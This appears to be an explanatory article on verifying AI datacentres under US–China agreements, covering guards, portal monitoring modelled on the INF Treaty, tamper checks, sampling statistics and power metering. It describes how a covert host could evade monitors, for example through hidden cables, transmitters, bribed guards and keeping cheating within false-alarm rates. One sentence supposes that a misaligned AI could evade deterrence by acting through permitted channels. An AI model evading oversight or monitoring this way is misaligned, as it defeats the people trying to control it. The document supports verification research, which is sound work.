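# Physical security measures for verifying AI datacentres: guards, power sensors, seals and radio monitoring

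## Why AI agreements would need checks inside the building

Physical verification of AI datacentres means checking how a party uses its AI computers by monitoring the building and the equipment in it. This includes tracking who enters, measuring how much electricity the machines draw, detecting radio transmissions and checking that seals are intact. Researchers have developed the idea mainly for agreements between rival states, especially the United States and China, neither of which would trust the other's account of what runs inside its largest computing sites. Physical verification is part of a wider field called compute governance, which tries to steer AI by regulating the hardware it needs.

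Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Data and algorithms are files that can be sent across a border in seconds. Compute is a physical asset, which is why Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge it easier to put verifiable controls on than the other two. Serious developers also need accelerators, the chips specialised for AI computation, because these far outperform ordinary hardware. Accelerators come from a narrow supply chain, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory than hunt for secret datacentres. But the best consumer graphics cards come close to specialised AI chips, as Harack and colleagues note, so an agreement might have to cover those too or limit what they can do.

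Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are doing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, gives examples of claims a government might want proved: that certain machines only run finished models ("inference") and never train new ones, or that the model in use passed agreed tests. Satellite images can't show this. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that an accurate figure for the energy reaching a site would give a rough estimate of the computation done there, but they expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. More detailed checks require people or equipment inside the building.

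### From the chip to the site

Accelerators sit in servers, commonly eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors and network cards. A rack is a cabinet of servers, and a pod is a group of racks, often eight, that the operator installs as one unit. Pods fill a data hall, and a site has one or more halls. The pod matters most for verification because very fast links connect its chips, so a large model can run entirely within it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a complete monitoring design, treats a pod of a few hundred accelerators as the smallest useful unit to draw a boundary around. Training may need a boundary as large as the whole cluster.

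Data reaches the machines over two kinds of network. The frontend network carries users' requests, the model's replies, file transfers and administrators' commands. The backend networks carry the intermediate numbers that chips exchange while they share a computation, plus traffic to and from storage. The frontend is easier to monitor because it carries far less traffic, and it also carries the readable text.

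Power and cooling run on their own lines. In July 2026, the datacentre company Vantage let the television station TMJ4 into a site in Sterling, Virginia. The crew went through double badge-controlled doors, past a large electrical room connected to the grid, backup batteries and diesel generators, and up to the chillers on the roof. A closed loop, filled once with 11.8 million gallons of water, carries heat to the chillers. Vantage says 130 employees work on that campus, along with another 300 people who work for customers and vendors.

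Nearly everything described above can both help and hinder an inspector. Chips turn electricity into heat, so an inspector can tell whether the machines are working by measuring either the power cables or the coolant pipes, but a meter on the grid connection misses whatever the generators supply. Power cables can also carry signals. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* ranks them with airborne radio as the hidden channels of highest capacity. Any of the several hundred people with legitimate reasons to be in the building could also carry something in.

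### Host, verifier and the covert adversary

The host (called the "prover" in technical papers) is the party whose datacentre is monitored, and the verifier is the party that wants evidence that the host is following the rules. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be the host for its own datacentres and the verifier for the other's.

Most designers make the pessimistic assumption that the host and the verifier are each a government acting together with all its companies. They assume that the host wants to break the rules undetected and that the verifier wants to steal the host's secrets, including the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). A measure that satisfies the verifier by exposing the weights is useless because no host would agree to it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central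 political difficulty for some of the agreements they examine.

Against a host with the best hackers in the world, it might seem that monitoring has to be perfect. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues otherwise, borrowing a model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary is one that will cheat only where it expects to get away with it. Cheating is deterred when

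*p × C > G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain. If exposure would cost the host five times what the violation would bring, any detection chance above 20% is enough. The risk also piles up. A host that runs a 10% risk with each violation, and needs twenty of them to get anywhere, has about an 88% chance of exposure by the end, provided the risks are independent. An open attacker can fail a thousand times and try again, while a covert one can't afford to fail once.

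The same reasoning lets the verifier check a random sample of the host's records instead of all of them. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *n* random checks hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Three hundred checks give about a 95% chance of catching a host that falsifies 1% of its records, and three thousand give the same chance if it falsifies 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the datacentre. The calculation assumes that checking a false record always exposes it.

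The model has limits, partly because *p* is the only term in it that engineering can change. A government convinced that a lead in AI would decide a great-power contest might put *G* above any penalty that other states could impose, and no realistic amount of monitoring would then deter it. A host can also rehearse on a private replica of the monitoring equipment and attempt only what worked there.

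False alarms seem to be the hardest objection to answer. A mismatch in the records could come from cheating, a cosmic ray flipping a bit, or faulty checking software. A host that knows this can keep the mismatches caused by its cheating within the normal error rate and blame each alarm on a glitch. One commenter on the draft argued that the false-alarm rate therefore limits how far any later investigation could assign blame, whoever conducts it. The draft calls for testing to learn which false alarms are typical, and for an agreed series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of error or malice, but it doesn't work out the steps. Physical evidence may help a little, because a transmitter hidden in a rack is harder to explain away than a wrong number, though a cracked seal may not be.

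Another commenter pointed out that the model covers states, not AI systems. The risk of being caught might not deter a misaligned AI that acts through permitted channels.

### Three claims

Physical measures can support three claims about a group of machines:

- The machines are off.
- They have no undeclared links, meaning that data enters and leaves only by paths the host has declared and the verifier monitors.
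- Nothing has been altered since the last check: same chips, same cabling, same monitoring devices, all as the inspectors left them.

None of these shows a verifier what a running chip is computing. The proposals use digital methods for that, which assume there are no hidden links and no tampering.

A network tap is a device on a data cable that copies or fingerprints the traffic passing through. In the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, taps turn the traffic into hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data inside a sealed-off checking facility on its own site. The host can't substitute innocent data, because the hashes wouldn't match. But a tap records only the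 cable it sits on. If a second path leads out of the pod, a forbidden job can use it without appearing in the tap's record. If a technician moves the cable, the tap records whatever traffic the host chooses to send through it. The draft paper therefore makes physical security a prerequisite.

Recomputation means running a sample of the declared work again and comparing results. It works only if the second run can reproduce the first, so the host has to log the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model was split across chips and how many requests were processed together. A commenter on the draft objected that exact replay would be a re-engineering nightmare for a whole fleet. After the draft's author cited tests on common inference software, the commenter dropped the objection for inference but not for training. Even perfect replay confirms only the work the host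 declared. To rule out other work, the verifier has to know how many chips there are and how busy they were, then show that the declared jobs account for that time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. It fails if the host can add chips between inspections.

On-chip security builds the check into the accelerator. Leading products already include features such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which shields a computation from the machine's owner. A chip can sign statements about its software or location with a secret key. However, anyone who extracts the key can forge the statements, as Scher and Thiergart warn for location reports, and a host has unlimited time to try this on its own chips. Rival states also have little reason to trust each other's chips. Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to verify the full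 structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it.

Cryptography may reduce the amount of equipment a verifier has to trust, but some trusted equipment is still needed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes software, released in November by the AI company Anthropic and academic and industry partners, that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. In tests on a model of 400 billion parameters, the overhead was about 72 times per GPU compared with ordinary serving, which might be acceptable for a small sample of replies. Even with such a proof, a verifier can't tell what else the machines computed that day or where they sent the results.

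Harack and colleagues describe two verification schemes, one using confidential computing and the other monitored networks. For both, they explicitly assume that all the hardware involved has passed a joint inspection and remains under continuous monitoring.

A shutdown would need different checks. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, observes that the digital tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing datacentres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The tools would then allow the datacentres to turn back on. This seems right, because a machine that is off has no workload to classify, and a hidden cable to it carries nothing. The verifier mainly needs to know that the chips draw no power and that nobody has moved them to run elsewhere.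 The drawback is that a shutdown also stops harmless work.

Scher and Thiergart describe an intermediate option that relies heavily on there being no hidden links. A group of, say, 128 chips can communicate freely with each other, but their connection to the outside is slowed until it can carry text, though not the far larger updates that chips exchange in training. The group can then answer users but can't usefully join a large distributed training run, and the verifier doesn't need access to the host's code.

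All of this concerns buildings the verifier knows about. Finding secret ones is a separate job for chip tracking and intelligence services. That job may be manageable, since Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast on a 2026 proposal called Plan A, estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large datacentres that could be declared.

### From lists of methods to pilot racks

The early reports catalogued possible verification methods. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues listed ten and sorted them by how much cooperation each needs. They classed energy monitoring as a method a state can use from outside, and datacentre inspections as one that needs the other side's consent. For each outside method they described a way to evade it, such as putting the datacentre inside a power plant. They also doubted that inspections would reveal forbidden training unless the chips kept activity logs. In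 November that year, Scher and Thiergart found that most of the technical methods were years from use, but argued that physical access can often replace them, because inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras straight away.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed six largely independent layers of verification: chip security features, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They thought any one layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, but that a cheat could probably get round the chip-based and device-based layers until much more research was done. Harack and colleagues (2025) judged that rules on datacentre computation could not be verified at the time, but could be after five years of serious effort. They expected add-on devices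 to take perhaps several months of focused work, and new chips several years. They listed techniques for inspecting datacentre hardware and guarding it against local attack among the research still to be done.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the verifier continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers, the cabling of the taps, and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would check optical parts, sensors and any seals at random intervals. Each side would still distrust any chip it hadn't made itself, no matter how often it inspected the chip.

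Hardware projects followed in 2026. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. The startup Lucid Computing runs racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to defeat, and the team publishes its failures as well as its successes. These projects cover only a few racks, far less than a full data hall, but they are the first to test these arguments against real attackers.

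Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Plan A, under which chip factories, chip buyers and datacentres would all register and submit to inspection. Critics called this a global panopticon; the reply was that American law already treats makers and sellers of medicines like Xanax in much the same way. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to speed up the development of verification technology, even though they aren't sure that slowing AI down would be worthwhile.

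### Where agreement stands in December 2026

Washington and Beijing do not yet have an agreement that these measures could verify. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

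Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military decision made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, and quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

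Outside checking is advancing faster domestically than internationally. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met White House officials on 3 December about an accord under which they are to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further, with outside evaluators permanently embedded in each company and coordination among democracies. Global coordination is the last of the three steps in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These auditors and evaluators work with the company's consent and under its own country's laws, so they don't have to operate inside a hostile state.

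A 2026 appeal for more people to join verification research, *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, concedes that governments currently favour acceleration and that the possibility of verification alone probably won't change that. The case for starting now is that if leaders do come to see AI as an extreme risk, they may want a deal sooner than anyone could design and test the equipment from scratch.

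## Guards, entry control and inspections

Commercial datacentres already control who gets in. A typical site has a fence, guards at the gate, badge readers on the doors, cameras in the halls and locked cages around the racks of customers who share a room. Visitors sign in, and staff escort them. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a British government body, publishes advice on these measures. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) treats force and stealth differently. Against thieves and terrorists, it advises owners to look well defended, detect an attack early and slow the attackers down until help comes. Delay is little use against spies, who hope their visit will never be discovered, so for them it recommends putting barriers, access controls and detectors as close to the asset as possible. This also helps against insiders.

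Some of the advice concerns openings that people forget. Ducts wide enough for a person need grilles, and narrower ones may need mesh, since someone inside could use them to pass material around the security checks. Cable pits need locks and monitoring. The meet-me room, where the building's network joins those of telecoms companies, counts as part of the perimeter. The version for customers, NPSA's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings*, is largely a list of questions for the operator, such as what checks cleaners go through, how many guards are on site, who staffs the control room, and whether the customer could install its own detectors at the rack, room or hall.

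These measures protect the owner. Under an AI agreement, the owner is the party being checked, so the same measures prove nothing to a rival. The owner employs the guards, issues the badges, keeps the entry log and stores the camera footage. If it wants to bring in undeclared accelerators, its guards will let them through. The entry log might be accurate, but a verifier can't tell whether it has been edited.

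Scher and Thiergart expect that existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough, provided both sides can monitor them.

### Where to draw the boundary

A verifier has to choose whether to put guards, searches and network taps around the whole site, each hall, each pod or each rack. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study of how to stop data leaving by hidden routes, describes the trade-off. If each boundary encloses a smaller area, fewer machines can communicate unmonitored inside it, but the verifier has to pay for more boundaries.

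A boundary at the fence is the cheapest, because a site has few gates and few fibres leading out. It suits rules about what may leave the site, such as a ban on moving chips elsewhere. But tens of thousands of accelerators inside the fence can exchange data freely, and someone at the gate can't tell whether they are answering users or training a new model. A boundary around one hall has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It seems most useful where a host keeps monitored and unmonitored machines on the same site, but it adds crossings to watch, such as internal doors and cable trays.

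MIRI's example design puts the boundary around a pod of eight Nvidia racks with 72 accelerators each, or 576 in all. Answering users takes only a few gigabits per second of traffic in and out of the pod. But operators often split the work so that one pod processes prompts and another generates replies, and the two exchange a great deal of data. The boundary then has to include both pods, or the operator has to rearrange the work so that each pod does both jobs. In either case, several hundred accelerators inside the boundary can still exchange any data unobserved.

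Boundaries around single racks would expose the traffic between racks, which a large training run depends on. A host could still run an undeclared model within a rack, because MIRI estimates that a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of even the largest current models. Single-rack boundaries would also require eight times as many enclosures.

Repairs complicate the choice of boundary because accelerators fail often. A technician can carry a spare from the storeroom to the rack without crossing a boundary at the fence, but every replacement crosses a boundary at the rack. Harack and colleagues point out that a repair puts the earlier verification at risk unless an inspector oversees it, and they want research into how much efficiency the host would lose by waiting for an inspector. They also suggest leaving at least a few feet between a pod and any other hardware, which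 makes it easier to see that nothing bridges the gap.

Harack and colleagues sketch one arrangement that would need no resident guards. Both sides would inspect a small datacentre built into a shipping container, fit it with tamper sensors, and let the host take it to a secret location. If the container stopped reporting for more than an agreed number of seconds, the host would have to bring it back for reinspection. The idea is meant for militaries, which can't reveal where their computers are. The drawback is that broken chips stay broken until the container's next visit to the inspection facility. They call the whole proposal highly speculative.

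In ordinary datacentres, guards and devices can secure different boundaries, with guards at the fence and doors, and taps and enclosures around each pod. MIRI proposes roughly this arrangement.

### Checking what goes in and out

Portal monitoring means checking everything that passes through a site's few permitted entrances, while patrols or sensors make sure that nobody uses another way. Scher and Thiergart propose it for datacentres mainly to stop chips from disappearing, and they think it could be ready in under two years. The best-documented version comes from a missile treaty, and a datacentre could borrow its steps. A delivery of replacement accelerators might go like this:

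1. The host declares the delivery in advance, with the number of parts and their serial numbers.
2. Guards at the portal stop the vehicle, weigh it, open the crates and compare the contents with the declaration. They search the people as well.
3. Both sides sign a log entry, and each keeps a copy.
4. A guard and one of the host's staff escort the parts to the rack and watch the technician fit them.
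5. The failed parts go back to the portal under the same escort, and guards check them against the log before they leave.

The number of chips inside should equal the first count, plus the arrivals and minus the departures recorded in the log. Inspectors can check that figure by going into the hall and looking for a random sample of the chips that should be there, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.

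### Votkinsk and Magna

The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of them, the SS-20, and went on assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, but the second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25. American inspectors therefore had to look for a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister, and they had no right to enter the factory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

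In return, Soviet inspectors watched Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, a privately owned plant that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it is the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously.

The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each plant one main portal and at most two other exits, with sensors on them. The host had to declare any shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile before it reached the portal. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle on its way out, and anything too small or too light went through without further checks. If the host said a large vehicle held no missile, the inspectors looked inside, and the host had to prove that no big container or covering there hid a banned one. If the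 vehicle held a permitted missile, they could weigh, measure and X-ray the canister, and eight times a year they could look inside one. Someone from each side signed the measurements, and the inspectors' team leader handed over a written report every month.

Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988, with 24 Americans at Votkinsk and 22 Soviets at Magna. The Magna plant covered 185 acres inside a two-mile fence, and between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Soviet inspectors' monitoring equipment took more than a year to arrive, so at first they used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether a declared cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage. The Federation of American Scientists describes a handful of American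 officers at Votkinsk working with 23 employees of a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, including civil engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. Everyone took turns on watch, and a nurse who joined in 1991 recalled working 12-hour shifts several times a week.

The worst dispute was over the X-ray machine, CargoScan, which the Americans regarded as essential for telling the missiles apart. The Soviets had to approve it first and raised objections about data storage, safety and procedures. On 1 March 1990 a railcar with a missile left the plant and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, and the railcar sat in a building in the American compound for eight days while both governments argued. On 9 March the Soviets took it away unscanned, and two more railcars left the same day. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans did get the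 first canister opened, as the treaty entitled them to, and measured the other two railcars by hand. After the US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures. CargoScan was working by the end of March, about 20 months after the monitoring began.

A host could obstruct a datacentre inspection in the same way, by repeatedly finding problems with the instrument without ever refusing the inspection. The Americans at Votkinsk had cruder methods to fall back on, and an agreement on AI would need some too.

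INF monitoring at both plants ended on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired. The START treaty also provided for portal monitoring at two sites in the former Soviet Union and one in the United States, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the INF system or the other strongest nuclear verification systems, and every known attempt at a serious violation came to light. This record cannot include violations that stayed secret.

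Datacentres are harder to monitor than missile plants because the items that matter can be much smaller. At Votkinsk and Magna, inspectors could let through anything smaller than a missile stage. An accelerator fits in a backpack, a flash drive fits in a pocket, and optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick. The missile inspectors also checked only what came out, whereas a verifier of AI rules must also look for hidden equipment going in. A portal should still work well against moving chips in bulk, since a thousand accelerators need a truck, but it can only make smuggling a single small device riskier.

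Staffing would also differ. Thirty people could cover Magna's gate because they were checking vehicles. About 430 people work at the Vantage campus in Virginia, and a portal there would have to search most of them every day.

### Who stands guard

If an agreement ordered a shutdown, guards might be the main tool. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require hosts to power off any AI hardware whose use nobody can verify. On-site inspectors, or another approved method, would then continually confirm that it stays off.

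The guards could come from the rival state or from an international body. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors 47% of the time. The paper favours an institution for a large AI treaty, partly because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and partly because a state can less easily dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. For a deal between only the United States and China, past treaties suggest placing Chinese guards at American sites and American guards at Chinese ones.

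Under the INF protocol, all inspectors had to be citizens of the inspecting state. The host could reject a proposed resident inspector within 20 days of seeing the name. Teams could split up on site into groups of at least two, and the host's escorts could go everywhere with them. Opening the store of inspection equipment required a key from each side.

The rule that nobody works alone is mainly a defence against bribery and recruitment. Suppose, for illustration, that the host could win over one guard in twenty. A lone guard would then have a 5% chance of being corrupt. If the verifier picks pairs at random and the two guards' loyalties are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is only 0.25%. But the loyalties of guards who share an employer, a dormitory and a circle of friends are probably not independent. MIRI suggests teams from several organisations whose members keep watch on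 each other. Mixing nationalities should also help, because a spy service that can recruit in one country may have few contacts in another. Guards from the host's own country don't count towards the pair. A verifier's guard accompanied by a host's escort is effectively alone in guarding against cheating by the host, although the escort does protect the host's secrets.

Recruiting guards is also risky for a covert adversary, because any guard who refuses a bribe can report it, and the report is evidence of an attempt to cheat. A random rota increases this risk, since the host must recruit many more guards before it can count on having a pair of them at the right door on the right night.

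Living conditions at an inspection site may weaken inspectors' loyalty. At Votkinsk, 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres and had to request permission to leave 24 hours ahead. The Soviets often refused, and escorts accompanied every outing, but friendships still formed. The Soviet Defence Ministry had hired a group of young women with language degrees to deal with the mostly male American inspectors, and The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that some marriages followed. Nothing suggests that these couples betrayed anyone, but any intelligence service would want to know about them.

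Rotating staff limits such ties. The American team leader at Votkinsk changed every month or two during 1990. But frequent rotation also loses experience, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame a seven-year limit on employment for a brain drain at the organisation that polices the chemical weapons ban. They also see a recruitment problem in pay, since inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This gap seems to create a bribery risk too, because a host could let it be known that former inspectors find good jobs in its AI industry.

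### Checking the building against its plans

Guards at the fence can't see hidden rooms inside a building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material doesn't go into weapons, looks for such rooms through a process it calls design information verification. According to Baker, states must hand over the designs of their nuclear facilities, including floorplans. Inspectors compare these with the real building by eye, with simple tools for measuring length and with satellite images. Sometimes they bring equipment that can detect changes to a room or find other rooms underground nearby. They visit during and after construction.

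The main worry at a datacentre would be a hidden room containing an undeclared cluster. Inspectors could measure the building inside and out and ask about any space that the plans don't explain. A cluster also needs electricity and cooling, so they could follow the cables and pipes to check whether each one ends at a declared machine. These checks are far easier while the walls are still open, which is a reason to start with datacentres under construction. MIRI also considers a host that tunnels under the building and drills up into the servers. It proposes putting a plate of tempered glass beneath each rack, which would shatter if anyone drilled through it.

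Harack and colleagues think hosts have ample means of proving that a building contains certain hardware, in a certain arrangement, and nothing else. The work would be concentrated at the start. After that, inspectors might return only when the host wants to change or repair something, when the verifier suspects a problem, or at random.

Hosts may be reluctant to give verifiers the plans of a datacentre. NPSA advises anyone building a datacentre to share sensitive design information only with people who need it, and to keep it out of public planning records. A verifier would ask for that information, and in the worst case the verifier is a hostile state with an interest in sabotage.

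### Looking inside the machines

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to check on AI chips, classes physical inspection as something governments could deploy now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. That assessment seems right for visits in which inspectors count chips and look around. The review also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues whose top level adds short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and monitoring designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues judged the highest levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

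The lightest kind of inspection is a visual check, in which inspectors read serial numbers, follow cables and test whether a pod's metal enclosure leaks radio signals. MIRI thinks they could cover most of a datacentre's pods this way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a narrower visit, in which inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. A host might accept that more readily than a general tour. But a visual check misses anything inside a closed server.

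Opening a server means switching it off, so the host loses computing time. Opening it also exposes any ordinary component that the specification doesn't include, such as an undeclared hard drive that a host could use to keep data through a scheduled memory wipe.

X-rays show the inside of components that inspectors can't open without damaging them. The inspector compares the image with one of a part known to be good, a method electronics buyers already use to find counterfeits. The comparison will show no difference if the factory altered every part in the same way, including the reference part.

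Inspectors can search the deepest hiding places by destructive teardown, which means removing a rack and taking it apart with no time limit. MIRI's researcher can't say whether the inspector or the hider would have the advantage even then, but has an intuition that the prospect of teardown would deter a lot of cheating. Taking apart ten racks would destroy tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time. It would be cheaper to destroy only the components that are easy to replace and good for hiding things in.

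Choosing where to inspect the hardware is also a problem. If the verifier tests a part in its own laboratory and sends it back, the host may suspect that it now contains a bug. Harack and colleagues propose a shared facility where both sides examine the hardware together. Destroying a rack instead of returning it also removes the fear of a bug, but the host will still worry about any secrets in the rack's memory. The host will want to wipe the rack before handing it over, and the verifier will want to watch, since wiping could also remove evidence.

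### How many racks to check

Nobody is going to take apart every rack, so the verifier samples, as it does with the host's records. If the host has altered a fraction *p* of its racks, one picked at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*. For *n* racks from a large site, the chance that all are clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of finding at least one altered rack is whatever remains:

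*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

As with records, checking 300 racks at random gives about a 95% chance of catching a host that has altered 1% of its racks. Checking a record costs almost nothing, but a rack may cost millions of dollars.

If inspectors can take apart only ten racks, they have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of catching a host that has altered 1% of its racks. If the host has altered 20% of them, the chance rises to about 89%.

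| Share of racks altered | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, if a fraction *p* of racks has been altered, a 95% chance of detection takes about 3/*p* checks. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90% chance when it looks for diversion of the most sensitive nuclear materials from declared facilities. Reaching 90% with 1% of racks altered would take 230 checks.

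A small clean sample proves little. After ten clean teardowns, the verifier can say with 95% confidence only that the host has altered less than about 26% of its racks. After 300 clean checks, that limit falls to about 1%.

A 10% risk may still deter a covert adversary if it would lose more than ten times as much by being caught as it stands to gain. The chance of detection also grows over time if the alterations stay in place. If 1% of racks are altered, ten teardowns a month for a year give about a 70% chance of finding one, but they destroy 120 racks. It seems more sensible to combine the levels of inspection, with quick checks on hundreds of racks and teardowns on a few. A careful host will respond by hiding its devices where only a teardown would find them, so the 10% figure applies to the most serious cheating.

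The formula assumes that a check always finds any alteration present. If an inspector misses half of the alterations, 300 checks at 1% give a 78% chance of success instead of 95%. If the method can't detect a certain kind of device, checking more racks with it doesn't help.

### Small sites and single racks

In a small population the arithmetic changes, because inspectors don't check the same rack twice. Each clean rack they set aside makes it more likely that the next one is altered. If a site has *N* racks and the host has altered *K* of them, the exact chance of a find is

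*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. On a site with 400 racks, four of them altered, checking 300 gives a 99.6% chance of success, compared with 95% from the simpler formula. Checking all 400 makes it certain.

A host chooses how many racks to alter, and it may need only one. In that case, the chance that *n* random checks find it among *N* racks is *n*/*N*. Three hundred checks then give a 30% chance on a site with 1,000 racks and a 3% chance on a site with 10,000. The sample can stay the same size as the site grows only if the number of altered racks grows in proportion. A secret training run across many pods probably has to involve a lot of racks, and sampling is good at catching that. Slowly leaking a model's weights might need only one hidden transmitter, and random inspection is a weak defence against that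 on a very large site.

### Why visits should be a surprise

These figures hold only if the altered racks are still altered when the inspector arrives. A host given a week's notice can remove the devices and put them back after the inspection, so the inspector would sample only unaltered racks.

The INF protocol gave hosts little notice of inspections. For inspections away from the two monitored plants, the team flew into an agreed airport and could wait until after landing to name the site. The host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there. Briefings on arrival could take no more than an hour, and no vehicle that could carry a missile could leave the site unsearched until the inspection was over. Nine hours left little time to hide a missile, but it would give someone at a datacentre plenty of time to unplug a transmitter.

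Resident guards could shorten the notice for an inspection to minutes if they have a legal right to enter the halls, because they are already on site. Anything the host tries to remove in a hurry also has to go past them. The racks should be chosen just as late, since a host that knows the list beforehand can move compliant machines into those racks. The two sides would therefore draw rack numbers on the spot and freeze all movement until the check is over. They should use a method of drawing that both trust, because the host will otherwise suspect the verifier of picking the racks with the most valuable secrets.

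Unpredictable timing matters as much as short notice. If inspectors come on the first of every month, a host can cheat for three weeks and clean up in the fourth. If they come at random, once a month on average, cheating that lasts a week goes undetected about 79% of the time, and cheating that lasts three months only about 5%. The IAEA sets its intervals at one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. For AI, the interval would depend on how quickly someone could do something useful with the forbidden computation, and that time is likely to shrink as algorithms improve. Where routine visits are too far apart for inspectors to notice that chips have been removed and returned, Scher and Thiergart would add continuous monitoring with cameras and perimeter controls.

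Many treaties allow a state to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that anomalies in the monitoring data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

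## Measuring power and heat to tell whether machines are running

Chips turn electricity into heat, so a verifier can monitor their power cables or their cooling without opening a machine or reading its data. The simplest claim to check this way is that a machine is off. But "off" can mean several conditions, some of which a host can reverse in seconds while others take days.

### Degrees of "off"

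The restart times in this table are rough estimates for a host with staff and tools ready.

| State | What it means | How a verifier confirms it | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Switched on, with no work running | Continuous metering shows a low draw | Under a second |
| Shut down | Accelerators unpowered, servers still plugged in | Rack meter shows only standby power | About ten minutes for a server, an hour or more for a cluster |
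| Breaker locked open | The switch feeding the rack is open and padlocked, with a seal on the lock | Voltage test at the rack | Under an hour for a rack, plus the cluster's start-up |
| Power cables removed | No cable reaches the rack | Visual check | Hours for a few racks, days for a hall |
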